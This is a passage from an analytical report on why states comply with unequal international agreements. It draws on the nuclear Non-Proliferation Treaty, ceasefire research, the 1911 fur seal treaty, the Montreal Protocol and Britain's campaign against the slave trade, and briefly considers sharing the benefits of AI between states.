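Researchers disagree about how much the written terms matter. Fortna (2003), in *Scraps of Paper?*, found that stronger agreements made peace last longer, even after accounting for relative power and how decisive the victory was. Demilitarised zones, outside guarantees, peacekeepers and joint commissions for settling disputes all affected how long it lasted. Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008), in *Ensuring Peace*, expanded Fortna's data to cover ceasefires after wars between states from 1914 to 2001 and found that the strength of the agreement had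 almost no effect. Peace lasted longer when the victor replaced the loser's government. This effect faded over time if the new government was a puppet, but not if it was a democracy.

These studies measure whether fighting resumed, and peace can last even when the terms of a settlement collapse. Their finding that the settlements that lasted were those dictated by a stronger side is therefore weaker evidence against the parity thesis than it first appears. In 1935, Germany was openly violating the Treaty of Versailles while Europe was still at peace. Rome's destruction of Carthage would also count as a complete success by this measure, because the two never fought again.

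The evidence also has a selection problem, which *Interstate Peacekeeping* (Fortna 2004) illustrates with peacekeepers. It finds that they help significantly, after accounting for their tendency to go where peace is most fragile. Without that adjustment they look useless or even harmful, because war resumed in more than half of the cases where they were present. Imposed settlements may have the opposite bias and look more effective than they are. A state can usually dictate terms only to a rival too weak to resist, and such a rival is unlikely to start another war soon, whatever the terms.

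Fortna also reports an earlier finding by Suzanne Werner that changes in relative power after a settlement are the most important cause of renewed war. Germany in the 1930s fits this finding, and so does Russia, which was far stronger when it seized Crimea than when it signed the Budapest Memorandum. Libya and Iran fit it less well, because the United States was already far stronger than either when it made its offers, and it later changed its policy without a large shift in relative power.

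## Why do most states accept a nuclear treaty that favours five of them?

Nearly every country has joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), and defeat and heavy pressure can't explain why. The treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to have them. It took effect in 1970, and the United Nations (2026) counts 191 parties, a figure that still includes North Korea. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons: the five the treaty recognises, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea.

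### Two classes of member

A country counts as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China, the last of the five to do so, first tested one in 1964. No other country can qualify, however powerful it becomes, so the terms can't adjust as the balance of power shifts.

These articles contain the main bargain:

- Article I: the five must not give anyone nuclear weapons or help other states to make them.
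- Article II: all other members must not make or acquire them.
- Article III: those other members must let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons.
- Article IV: every member has a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and members that can help others develop it should do so.
- Article VI: every member must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. There is no deadline.

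Article X, like the ABM Treaty, lets a member leave over "extraordinary events". The member must give three months' notice and explain those events to the other members and the UN Security Council.

Under the standard inspection agreement, a country declares its nuclear material, and the Agency checks the declaration with measurements, seals and cameras. The Agency aims to detect within about a month if a country diverts 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. Other states would then have time to act before the country builds a bomb.

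But inspectors can miss what a country doesn't declare. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been doing secret weapons work beside buildings they had visited. The Agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. It is voluntary, and more than 140 states have brought it into force.

*The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* points out that neither the treaty nor the Agency was designed to punish violators. The Agency can report a violation to the Security Council, but the same five nuclear powers each hold a veto there. States must therefore comply mostly for reasons other than fear of punishment.

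### Most members never wanted a bomb

About 30 countries have at least considered building nuclear weapons since 1945. The other 160 or so had no plans to acquire them when they agreed in the treaty not to.

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, models the spread of nuclear weapons as many separate prisoner's dilemmas between local rivals. Let z be what a state gains if it alone has the bomb, which is also what it loses if only its rival has one. Let c be the cost of building a bomb, a the reward for joining the treaty and d the penalty for staying out. A state that intends to comply will join if

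a + d ≥ z − c

Suppose a bomb costs 2, and three countries have rivalries that make it worth 3, 6 and 12 to them. They need incentives of 1, 4 and 10 to forgo it. A single treaty that satisfied all three would have to offer each of them 10, or 30 in total. It is much cheaper to offer a treaty worth 1 to each member, give the second country another 3 privately, and leave the third outside. That costs 5, plus the cost of penalising the third country.

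Verdier finds much the same pattern in the real treaty. Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco joined quickly on the standard terms. South Korea and Taiwan also needed private promises or threats. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out.

One of Verdier's own examples fits a trust dilemma better than a prisoner's dilemma. In 1963 the Swedish prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly. He said it did not want to, but that its choice would depend on whether West Germany got them. Sweden could accept five nuclear powers as long as its neighbours also went without nuclear weapons, so West Germany's signature was probably worth more to it than any reward the treaty offered.

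Most states accept the treaty because they have no interest in building nuclear weapons. It was harder to retain countries that could build a bomb and had good reason to want one.

### Protection, and the threat of losing it

The United States promised to defend many countries without nuclear weapons so that they would not need their own. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that this promise was not enough. An ally in a dangerous region can never be sure that its protector will still defend it in 20 years, so it may want both the alliance and the bomb. To stop it, the protector must threaten to withdraw its protection if the ally builds a bomb and promise to maintain it if the ally doesn't. The threat works only if the ally depends heavily on that protection.

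Gerzhoy counts 27 American client states during the Cold War, and 12 of them explored or pursued nuclear weapons despite American protection. West Germany was one of the 12, even though it hosted hundreds of thousands of American troops and its own soldiers had physical access to American nuclear weapons. In the late 1950s it discussed building a bomb with France and Italy. President Kennedy later threatened to withdraw American troops from Europe unless West Germany limited its military cooperation with France. West Germany signed the NPT in 1969, and Gerzhoy attributes that decision to a combination of American threats and assurances.

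Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds this argument convincing but asks how much assurance an ally needs. West German interest in the bomb revived when President Johnson dropped a plan for a shared NATO nuclear force, even though the troops remained.

South Korea is a good test of whether American protection keeps states from seeking nuclear weapons, because that protection weakened more than once. The United States withdrew about 20,000 troops in 1971, and President Park Chung-hee began a nuclear weapons programme soon afterwards. When South Korea arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, the United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction there, but also promised to keep its forces in the country. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and gave up the French plant.

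Two years later President Carter planned to withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea, and worries that it would build a bomb returned. According to *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018), South Korea was still violating its inspection obligations in the early 1980s. Taiwan also resumed suspicious nuclear work after the United States pressed it to stop in the 1970s, and in 1988 the United States made it shut down a reactor.

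Lanoszka doubts that threats of abandonment did much to stop allies from building nuclear weapons. If an ally wants a bomb because it fears abandonment, a threat to abandon it should make the fear worse. He thinks economic and technological leverage is more effective, and that preventing interest in a bomb is easier than ending it. South Korea fits his account fairly well, since the American threat that Verdier describes concerned reactor fuel. Gerzhoy answers that a very dependent ally can't replace its protector in the years it would take to build a bomb.

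Both accounts rely on inequality, because an ally as strong as the United States would have had little reason to give in. Britain and France, which depended on the United States less than West Germany did, built nuclear weapons and kept them.

### Sanctions that nobody sees working

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that sanctions work better than their record suggests. The record includes Pakistan and North Korea, which both built nuclear weapons while under sanctions. It leaves out governments that never started a weapons programme because they feared sanctions. The governments that do get sanctioned are mostly those that had already decided to accept sanctions.

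Congress wrote the threat of sanctions into law in the late 1970s. Nicholas Miller finds that sanctions have since failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way but have deterred governments from starting new ones. Nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of his work.

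A fall in new programmes could have other causes, such as the treaty itself or pressure from Moscow. Miller's thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), gives better evidence that after the policy changed, countries that depended on the United States were less likely to pursue the bomb. Lanoszka objects that Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan quietly, to avoid alarming China and Japan, so other governments may not have noticed the warning.

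American enforcement was also uneven. The United States cut aid to Pakistan over its nuclear programme in 1979, but wanted Pakistan's help after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said Washington still objected to the programme but would "set that aside for the time being". When India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, the United States imposed sanctions on both but waived nearly all of them by the end of the year. Kaplow (2015) notes that punishment is nearly always at the discretion of the state imposing it.

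A threat of sanctions also needs a believable promise to lift them. Miller (2019) recommends quick, substantial relief once a country agrees to a deal. That promise has been harder to believe since the United States left the Iran deal. Bell et al. (2023) expect future deals to require more from the United States because its sources of influence are shrinking.

### Reactors as a reward

Civil nuclear help was meant to be part of what states received in return for giving up the bomb, but it can also bring a country closer to having one. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, finds that nuclear trade contributed in varying degrees to eight countries' weapons programmes, including those of China, France and Israel. When several suppliers compete for a sale, the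 buyer can use that competition to negotiate looser conditions.

Most civil nuclear programmes don't lead to weapons. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller argues that a civil programme increases a country's technical ability but makes secret weapons work easier to detect. It also gives the country more to lose from sanctions, because its power stations need foreign fuel and parts.

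After India's test, the main suppliers began to restrict what they sold, and many countries without nuclear weapons complained that this broke the promise in Article IV. If members had stayed in the treaty for civil help, some should have left then, but none did, and membership kept growing. In 2008 the suppliers agreed to let India buy civil nuclear technology although it had never joined the treaty, and again no member left. Reactor sales probably helped persuade some countries to sign, but they seem to have mattered less than protection or the fear of a neighbour's bomb.

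### Washington and Moscow enforce it together

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) combines two familiar accounts of the NPT, as a cartel that the nuclear powers imposed on everyone else and as a bargain that most countries accepted willingly. In this account, a few countries would build a bomb unless a superpower stopped them, but coercing those few was practical only because most others complied voluntarily.

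Each superpower also needed the other's cooperation. If the United States had stopped its allies from getting nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union armed its own, it would have angered those allies and strengthened its enemy. Coe and Vaynman describe a private understanding that neither superpower would help a country evade the rules. In August 1977, for example, Soviet officials told Washington that their satellites had found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. American satellites confirmed it, several governments put pressure on South Africa, and it abandoned the test.

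Coe and Vaynman say that until well into the 1960s each superpower saw advantages in letting certain allies have the bomb. Both superpowers changed their minds after France became a more difficult partner in NATO and China broke with the Soviet Union.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti argues instead, in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), that the change came mainly from growing strategic parity. When the United States was largely safe from Soviet attack, it could share nuclear weapons with allies at little risk. Once the Soviet Union could hit American cities, any ally with its own bomb might drag the United States into a catastrophic war.

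Nuti thinks Moscow was mainly worried about West Germany. A Soviet diplomat said at the time that the treaty was directed against West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the Soviet Union didn't criticise it, partly because West Germany had by then committed to the treaty. Both superpowers enforced the rules less firmly where they had a more urgent interest.

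### Does the treaty itself make a difference?

States have so many other reasons to comply that the treaty might add nothing. A simple comparison of members and non-members can't settle this, because countries that don't want a bomb are more likely to join.

A nuclear treaty can look extremely effective without changing any country's behaviour, if most of its members never wanted nuclear weapons. In a hypothetical world of 100 countries, 80 have no interest in nuclear weapons and all join. Of the 20 that are interested, 4 join and 16 stay out. Half of the interested countries in each group then try to build a bomb, as they would have done without the treaty. That makes 2 of the 84 members, or about 2 per cent, and 8 of the 16 non-members, or 50 per cent.

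Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016. They used countries' choices about other treaties to estimate how willing each was to join treaties, then compared NPT members with non-members that had similar estimates. Countries that had ratified the NPT were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

Previous tests had given mixed results. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* cites 13 of them and asks whether statistics can answer the question at all. Fuhrmann and Lupu's correction works only if a country's record on other treaties shows how much it wants a bomb, but a country that readily joins treaties may still want one because it fears a neighbour. Few countries have stayed outside the treaty long enough to make good comparisons. The treaty may also restrain non-members by keeping their neighbours unarmed, in which case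 comparing members with non-members would understate its effect.

According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, the treaty could have its own effect in two main ways, by giving governments better information about each other and by creating domestic obstacles to breaking a promise. A country like Sweden needed the information, which let each government see that its neighbours were not building nuclear weapons either.

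### The countries that stayed out or left

India has always called the treaty discriminatory. It also had a rival in China, which had beaten it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb two years later. Joining would have left India permanently without a weapon that China could legally keep. Pakistan would not join without India, and Israel had hostile neighbours with much larger populations. These three cases support the parity thesis better than the treaty's members do, because each country had a rival nearby and judged that its safety required a bomb.

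North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. In 1993 it announced that it was leaving, then suspended the decision one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it declared its withdrawal, claiming that only that one day of notice remained. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Finke notes that the United Nations doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but this has had no visible effect on the weapons programme. North Korea was one of the world's poorest countries, and its threat to South Korea's capital, along with China's fear of a collapse on its border, made it hard to punish.

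Members that stayed also have a long-standing grievance. Argentina's diplomats called the NPT "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 today. But most of the cuts came from American and Russian decisions at the end of the Cold War, and none of the five nuclear powers has set a date for giving up its remaining weapons.

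The states without nuclear weapons lost much of their leverage in 1995, when the treaty's initial 25-year term ended. They could have renewed it for limited periods and demanded progress on disarmament each time. Instead, after a major American lobbying campaign, they agreed to extend it indefinitely. The nuclear powers made new promises in return, but the other members could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire.

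Frustrated governments instead negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for all its parties. It took effect in 2021 and has more than 70 parties, none of them nuclear-armed. Its supporters have also stayed in the NPT. They apparently resent the inequality but prefer it to a world where their neighbours are free to build bombs.

### Deadlock in New York

Members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty. The latest conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed statement, the third in a row to do so. Delegates last agreed on a substantive document in 2010 (Elbahtimy 2026, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*).

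The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four drafts. The United States insisted on mentioning Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). Viet then asked for agreement only on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) attributes the failure to disagreements over disarmament instead. Chatham House accepts that the text might have failed over something else if it had not failed over Iran.

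Viet may have been too gloomy in calling a third failed conference "disastrous for this regime", as reported in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Conferences also failed in 1980, 1990 and 2005, and the treaty's obligations apply whether or not diplomats agree on a statement.

A withdrawal would do more damage. After Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, Iranian legislators began preparing a bill to leave the treaty, but Iran still took part in the 2026 conference as a member. Saudi Arabia's crown prince has said that his country would need a bomb if Iran got one, and in 2023 South Korea's then president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said that his country might build one if the North Korean threat grew. If Iran did leave and build a bomb, countries that complied because their neighbours did would have to reconsider their own compliance.

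### A balance between the enforcers

Most NPT members are not rivals of the five nuclear powers, so their acceptance of unequal terms doesn't directly contradict the parity thesis. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, and the treaty limited them equally. Neither could give nuclear weapons to its allies, and each relied on the other to refrain too. According to Nuti, they agreed to this because each had become vulnerable to the other. A rough balance between the two main enforcers may therefore have helped create a treaty that was very unequal for everyone else.

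The United States and the Soviet Union were balanced more in vulnerability than in numbers. When the treaty opened for signature in 1968, the United States still had about three times as many warheads, but each country could do unbearable damage to the other, and that was enough, as it was in the SALT talks that followed.

The later record makes it harder to argue that the balance was necessary. Gheorghe thinks a single dominant power is best at stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, two rivals are worse, and several are worse still. Her counts look like this:

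| Period | Great powers | States that acquired nuclear weapons | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | Two, in bitter rivalry | 7 | One every 4 years |
| 1975–90 | Two, on better terms | 2 | One every 8 years |
| 1991–2014 | One | 1 | One in 24 years |

The first seven include the United States and the Soviet Union. The treaty and the sanctions laws also date from these years, so the number of great powers can't be the only explanation. Still, the treaty didn't weaken after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, as it should have if it had depended on a balance between its enforcers. France, China, Ukraine and Kazakhstan all joined within a few years. Russia kept its huge arsenal, but it had lost most of the money, allies and influence it needed to enforce the treaty on others.

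The balance of power probably mattered more for starting joint enforcement than for keeping it going, while relations between the great powers seem to have mattered throughout. Gheorghe finds that intense rivalry makes great powers worse at stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, even when their strength is unchanged. The Quincy Institute argued in January 2026 that Russia and China now obstruct sanctions they once supported. In 2024, for instance, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

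Julia Macdonald, another contributor to the 2017 forum, asked whether a rising China would want to join the United States in policing the treaty, as the Soviet Union had. China's vote alongside Russia and Iran in New York is a discouraging sign, though China has no obvious interest in a nuclear-armed Japan or South Korea. The Soviet Union, too, cared far more about a West German bomb than about the spread of nuclear weapons in general.

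## Can payments and trade penalties replace a balance of power?

Help with civil nuclear technology seems to have done little to keep countries in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Money and trade have played a much larger role in some agreements on less dangerous subjects, such as the 1911 treaty on hunting seals and the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Britain also paid other countries to give up the slave trade, then turned to its navy when the payments failed.

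### How inequality can help

Suppose states A and B must each spend 4 to comply with an agreement. Each state's compliance is worth 10 to A and 2 to B. A will comply whatever B does, because it spends 4 and gains 10, but B will not comply, because it would spend 4 and gain only 2.

| | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither complies | 0 | 0 |
| Only A complies | 6 | 2 |
| Both comply | 16 | 0 |
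| Both comply and A pays B 3 | 13 | 3 |

B's compliance would bring A another 10 and cost B 2, so any payment between 2 and 10 leaves both better off.

Now make the states equal, so that each act of compliance is worth 3 to both. Neither complies alone, although both would gain if both did. Each could offer to pay the other for complying, but the payments would cancel out, and a promise to pay would be as easy to break as a promise to comply. Barrett argued in *International Cooperation for Sale* (2001) that strong inequality can increase cooperation once states can pay each other. Inequality does little without payments, according to Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*

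Payments have to be enforceable too. Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that they have almost no effect by themselves. They mostly shift the enforcement problem from making rich states comply themselves to making them pay everyone else.

In the example, A could refuse to pay after B complies. It would save 3 once and lose 7 in every later year, so it keeps paying if it puts a weight of at least 0.30 on next year. B has no reason to cheat if A pays on delivery. If A pays in advance, B can take the money without complying, so it complies only if it puts a weight of at least 0.67 on next year.

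Having one large payer also helps. If the benefit of 10 were spread over ten states at 1 each, none would pay B's minimum of 2 alone, and each would hope the others paid.

A could instead threaten to cut off B's access to its market. If losing that access would leave B 3 worse off, B would comply without payment but end up with 0 instead of the 2 it had before. Barrett considers trade penalties fair only against states that want the benefit without helping to provide it, so a treaty that threatens other states should cover their costs. Penalties also tend to hurt the states that impose them, which makes many such threats hard to believe.

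A and B differ in how much they want the shared good, and A could be militarily weaker than B. The example therefore doesn't refute the parity thesis, which is about power. But it does point to a possible substitute for a balance of power, and the three cases show how well it worked.

### Buying out the seal hunters

Northern fur seals breed on a few islands and spend much of the year at sea. In 1911 the United States owned the largest breeding grounds, the Pribilof Islands off Alaska. Russia had the Commander Islands, and Japan had a small herd on Robben Island. Shirnina, in *The Fur Seals of Early American Alaska*, explains that Canada and Japan hunted mostly at sea. Hunters on land could pick out surplus males, but hunters at sea killed many pregnant females, and many of the seals they wounded sank or escaped.

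The United States first tried force, arresting Canadian sealers. This led to a dispute with Britain, which ran Canada's foreign policy. According to *The Bering Sea Fur Seal Arbitration* (2024), the two governments took the case to arbitration in 1893 but failed to save the seals. The tribunal ruled that the United States had no right to protect them beyond its territorial waters. In 1897 the United States, Russia and Japan signed a convention that needed Britain's agreement, but Britain refused, according to a note on the unperfected *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter*. The Pribilof herd fell from about a million in the 1870s to little more than 200,000 in 1912.

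The treaty of 1911 banned hunting at sea across the North Pacific and divided the skins taken on land. *International Convention—Fur Seals* (1911) sets these shares:

| Herd | United States | Russia | Japan | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 70% | 0% | 15% | 15% |
| Russian | 0% | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| Japanese | 10% | 10% | 70% | 10% |

If the United States took 60,000 skins, Japan would receive 9,000 without sending out a ship. The United States also advanced $200,000 each to Britain and Japan, which it would recoup from their later skins. In most years when it allowed no commercial killing, it owed each of them $10,000. These payments gave Canada and Japan money while the herd was still small, and they would receive more skins as it recovered.

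Any party could seize a ship caught hunting at sea, but had to hand it over to the ship's own country for trial. The parties also refused to import skins taken at sea, or skins from the three herds without an official mark. Most skins were sold in London, so a hunter from a country outside the treaty would have struggled to find a buyer. Barrett's *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century* lists deterring such newcomers among five reasons for the treaty's success. Without Britain, the 1897 convention would have had a serious gap here even if it had taken effect.

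NOAA Fisheries' *1961 Alaska Fur Seal Investigations* (1961) estimates that the Pribilof herd grew from about 200,000 to about 1.5 million in roughly 40 years.

The deal held mainly because of the shares of the catch, which the import ban protected from outsiders. No dominant state forced it through. Britain had the world's strongest navy, Japan had recently beaten Russia in a war, and the United States had already failed to coerce Canada's sealers. Canada and Japan could each ruin the herd, so it was worth paying both. Taking the same skins on land was also cheaper than at sea, and sealing ships and unmarked skins were fairly easy to spot.

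In October 1940 Japan gave the required 12 months' notice that it was leaving the treaty. It had complained for years that the seals ate too many fish. Its terms for a new treaty, reported in the American cable *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (1940), would have allowed hunting at sea, held the seal population at 850,000 and ended the sharing of skins. The herd's recovery had made Japan's share of the skins more valuable, but also made hunting at sea more tempting.

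Grew suggested in June 1941 that Japan might also be retaliating against the United States for ending their trade treaty. He doubted that Japanese sealers would profit much, since American import rules would probably keep their skins out of the United States. The trade penalty was therefore still in place, but relations between the two countries were collapsing for much larger reasons, and they were at war within months. The bargain still made sense once they were at peace, and in 1957 the same powers renewed the ban and again shared the skins under the *Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals*.

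### What it cost to bring in India and China

The Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and other chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Less ozone means more ultraviolet light and more skin cancer. Rich countries used most of the chemicals and had good reason to cut them even without help from poor ones. They were like state A in this respect.

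Developing countries that used small amounts of CFCs got an extra ten years to meet the limits. The extra time was not enough for India and China, and Western companies owned most of the substitutes. India and China together had 37 per cent of the world's people. They used few CFCs, but they would have offset much of the Western cuts if hundreds of millions of households had bought CFC refrigerators.

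India asked for a $1 billion fund and wanted the treaty to make technology transfer compulsory, according to The Hindu. UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990) proposed that the fund cover "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of switching to safer chemicals. In London in June 1990, governments agreed on up to $240 million for the first three years, a quarter of it from the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990). The fund would start at $160 million and grow by $40 million if China joined and another $40 million if India did. The parties promised to help transfer technology on fair terms but didn't make the transfers compulsory.

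China announced a year later that it would join, and the parties raised the fund to $200 million (Hansard, 1991). India joined in 1992. Neither country had signed before the fund existed, according to GRID-Arendal's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer*. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) also credits the treaty's success to the bargain over money and technology.

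Trade limits also gave countries a reason to join. Members could not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and they threatened to ban products made with those chemicals. Suppose that joining costs a country 2, and staying out costs it 0.05 in lost trade for each member. It stays out when there are 30 members, because it loses only 1.5 in trade, but joins when there are 50, because staying out would cost it 2.5. Barrett says the trade limits turned participation into a coordination game, in which each country wants to join if enough others do.

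He also explains why the threat was believable. Without trade limits, production could have moved to countries outside the treaty, so members that cut off trade were protecting their own investment. The punishment therefore hurt them less than it would have otherwise. In the 1990s, when Russia said it could not meet its deadline, the other parties hinted that they would restrict its trade. Russia eventually closed its CFC plants with the help of foreign money.

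Every UN member has now joined the protocol, and countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it originally targeted. But in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Researchers later used air samples to trace much of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again. The cheating went unnoticed for about six years, which was acceptable because the gas does its damage slowly.

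The rich countries have also kept paying, though poorer members have often complained about the amount. In 1997 Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement* objected that the fund had not covered costs as promised, and Down To Earth's *The road ahead* accused donors of trying to cut their commitments. Still, donors had pledged $2.7 billion by 2010, according to The Hindu.

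Rich countries joined the Montreal Protocol because they feared skin cancer, while most others joined because of payments and trade limits. The effects of the payments and trade limits are hard to separate because both began at about the same time. No single country dominated the treaty, but its early members together made most of the world's CFCs, so being cut off from trade with them was harmful. Cheap substitutes were probably essential, because they kept compliance costs low enough for a modest fund to cover. Without them, India and China would have had to choose between protecting the ozone layer and having refrigeration.

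The same combination may not work elsewhere. Barrett points out that almost every product involves some greenhouse gas emissions, so a similar trade penalty for climate change would have to cover most world trade. Countries might refuse to impose it because it would hurt them too much.

### Britain pays, then sends warships

British ships carried about half of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805. In 1807 Britain banned its own slave trade and expected other countries to follow, but they mostly took over the business instead.

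Britain then tried to buy their agreement. It paid Portugal £300,000 in 1815 and forgave what remained of a loan. In 1817 it paid Spain £400,000, which Spain put toward a squadron of Russian warships. Spain promised in return to end its slave trade by 1820, but its colony Cuba kept importing slaves until 1867. The payments failed for much the same reason as the advance payment in the example. Once Britain had paid, it had nothing more to withhold.

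Britain also lacked a good way to enforce the promises. In peacetime, a warship could not lawfully search a foreign merchant ship without the consent of that ship's country. Britain therefore asked other countries for a mutual right of search, courts with judges from both sides, and permission to seize ships fitted out for slaves even if none were on board. A slave ship could escape by switching to the flag of a country that had not agreed, often the United States. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, report that ships carried an average of 525,000 slaves per decade across the Atlantic from 1811 to 1850.

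Brazil promised in an 1826 treaty with Britain to end the slave trade and passed its own ban in 1831, but then imported hundreds of thousands more slaves. Many trace the Brazilian phrase *para inglês ver* ("for the English to see"), still used for something done only for show, to the 1831 law. When Brazil moved to end British searches in 1845, Parliament authorised the navy to search Brazilian ships anyway. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships. Brazil passed a new law that September and enforced it, and the trade soon collapsed.

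The raids were probably decisive in changing Brazil's policy, although some Brazilian leaders also feared slave revolts. At the peak of the campaign, more than 14 per cent of the British fleet was on anti-slavery patrol. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), the patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people, but reduced the trade only modestly before Brazil changed its policy.

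Britain was much more careful with strong countries. In 1841 it claimed a right to check whether ships flying the American flag were really American, then backed down. It suspended a search agreement with France in 1845 because the French were angry, and withdrew patrols from Cuban waters in 1858 because it feared the United States might seize the island. The United States did not agree to mutual searches until 1862, during its civil war.

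*A Case Study of the Construction of International Hierarchy* (Keene 2007) compares Britain's treaties with European powers, American republics, Muslim rulers and West African chiefs. Keene accepts that each partner's strength influenced the terms, but gives more weight to legal ideas about which peoples counted as "civilised". Those ideas may explain why the treaties took different forms, but they explain less well why Britain sent warships into Brazil's harbours and not into those of the United States.

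Naval coercion therefore did more than money, and it needed a dominant state facing a weak one. It also had no cheap substitute. Kaufmann and Pape note that sugar grown by free workers cost more than sugar grown by slaves. Until 1846, British import duties penalised slave-grown sugar by favouring sugar from Britain's own colonies, where slavery had ended. Parliament then began to remove this protection, just as Britain was sending more ships to suppress the slave trade. Demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba rose, and by the late 1840s the slave trade was close to its all-time peak.

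### When payment is not enough

Britain kept up its campaign against the slave trade for 60 years. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that it lost about 1.8 per cent of its national income a year and about 5,000 lives in total. Most of the money was lost trade, while diplomacy, courts and patrols took only about 0.05 per cent of national income. Kaufmann and Pape attribute Britain's persistence largely to Protestants outside the established church, who saw slavery as a national sin. After 1832 these voters made up about a fifth of the electorate, and elections were close enough for them to decide which party governed. In 1850 Parliament rejected an attempt to withdraw the African patrols.

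Few payers have supporters like that. Under the seal treaty, the United States avoided the problem by paying in skins, so a bad year cost it nothing extra beyond small fixed sums. The ozone fund needs new pledges every three years, but the amounts are small for the countries that pay them. A large payment that needs each new legislature's approval would be much less secure.

None of the goods that states gave up in these treaties was likely to decide a war. When a treaty restricts something a state considers vital to its security, the price of its compliance may be higher than anyone is willing to pay. If B in the example also valued the capability it gave up at 9 for its own defence, it would need at least 11 to comply, more than the 10 A would gain.

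North Korea illustrates both difficulties. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. The freeze held for eight years, but Congress was reluctant to fund the oil, construction of the reactors fell years behind, and North Korea secretly pursued another route to a bomb by enriching uranium. The deal collapsed in 2002. The payments usefully delayed the plutonium programme, but they did not make North Korea feel safe without a bomb.

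An offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that hold back would face the same two difficulties. The follower would have to believe that the benefits were worth more than the military power it was giving up. It would also have to trust the leader to keep sharing them later, when the follower might be too far behind for leaving the agreement to threaten the leader.

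## How have dominant states kept weaker partners in lasting institutions?

Some weak states have relied on a much stronger partner for decades, although they could do little to punish it for breaking its word. Most were its allies, not its rivals, so their cases test the parity thesis only indirectly. There is some evidence that unequal alliances last longer than equal ones, although they should be short-lived if the reasoning behind the thesis also applies to allies.

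### Trading freedom for protection

In 1991 the political scientist James Morrow described unequal alliances as a trade of security for autonomy. An alliance can give a state security, meaning the ability to preserve what it already has, or autonomy, meaning the freedom to change what it doesn't like. Equal allies mostly exchange security for security. In an unequal alliance, the strong state provides security, and the weak one gives up some autonomy by hosting bases or following its partner's foreign policy.

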